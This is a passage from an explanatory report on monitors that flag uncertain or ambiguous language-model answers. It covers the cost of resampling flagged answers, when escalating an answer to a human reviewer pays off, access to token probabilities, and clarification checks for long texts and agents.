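| One or more answers survive the CircleClar check | Accept if any valid answer will do; otherwise ask when several survive | Repeated lists, then a rewrite and several answers per candidate | Text only | Keeps errors that the model repeats |

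Running the expensive methods only on flagged answers saves money. In the invented example, the monitor flags 504 answers, so sampling 100 more for each would take 50,400 samples, compared with 100,000 for all the questions. Sampling ten more for each, and having a second model read each set of ten together, would take 5,040 samples and 504 readings.

Checking for ambiguity only when confidence is low misses the unclear questions that a model answers confidently. To catch these, a monitor would have to run a quick check of every question's wording before looking at confidence. It could search for missing details, such as a place or date, and for phrases such as "name one", which show that any valid answer is acceptable.

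Escalating an answer to a person makes sense when the expected harm from an error outweighs the time spent on a review. If a review takes 5 minutes and an error takes 10 minutes to fix, reviews save time only when precision is above 50%. In the invented example, reviewing the flags on single-answer questions would be worthwhile, but reviewing all flags would not. If each error took 100 minutes to fix, the required precision would be 5%, and even the flags on questions with several valid answers would be worth reviewing.

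Access to token probabilities can change from one model to the next, as it did between GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT models that Goloburda and colleagues tested. A developer who builds a monitor on these probabilities should check that the exact model offers them, and have a text-only method ready in case its successor doesn't. Hidden states are normally available only to those who run the model themselves.

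### Long texts and agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from short answers to factual questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested only English questions that models answered from memory and note that retrieved documents could introduce additional conflicts.

In a long text, low confidence can have a different cause in every sentence. One sentence may contain a doubtful date, while the next may have low confidence only because it could have covered another topic. Splitting the text into claims and asking a narrow question about each one, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies, turns most of the problem back into single-answer questions. The number of answers needed grows with the number of claims, so sampling 100 answers to clarified questions for each of 30 claims would take 3,000 answers.

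Agents also face many choices with several good options, such as which of two files to open first. Asking the user about each one would make an agent useless, and even a low rate of false alarms can interrupt most long tasks. If a monitor wrongly stops 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, a task of 50 correct steps has a 92% chance of at least one interruption. But a wrong guess about the user's intention at the first step can spoil all the work that follows.

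Evidence from tasks closer to agents' work is limited. Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar on 96 ambiguous requests for database queries, whose results they could compare. For GPT-5.5, CircleClar had an F1 of 48.6, below the 52.0 for asking once for a list, so its small advantage on factual questions did not extend to this task. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* leaves tasks such as booking a trip from ambiguous instructions to future work.

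For software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) looks for the clarifying question that the user can answer and that would most improve the finished work. An agent's monitor would need a similar test. It could ignore uncertainty about which file to open first if both orders lead to the same result, and have the agent ask the user when two readings of an instruction would lead to different programs.
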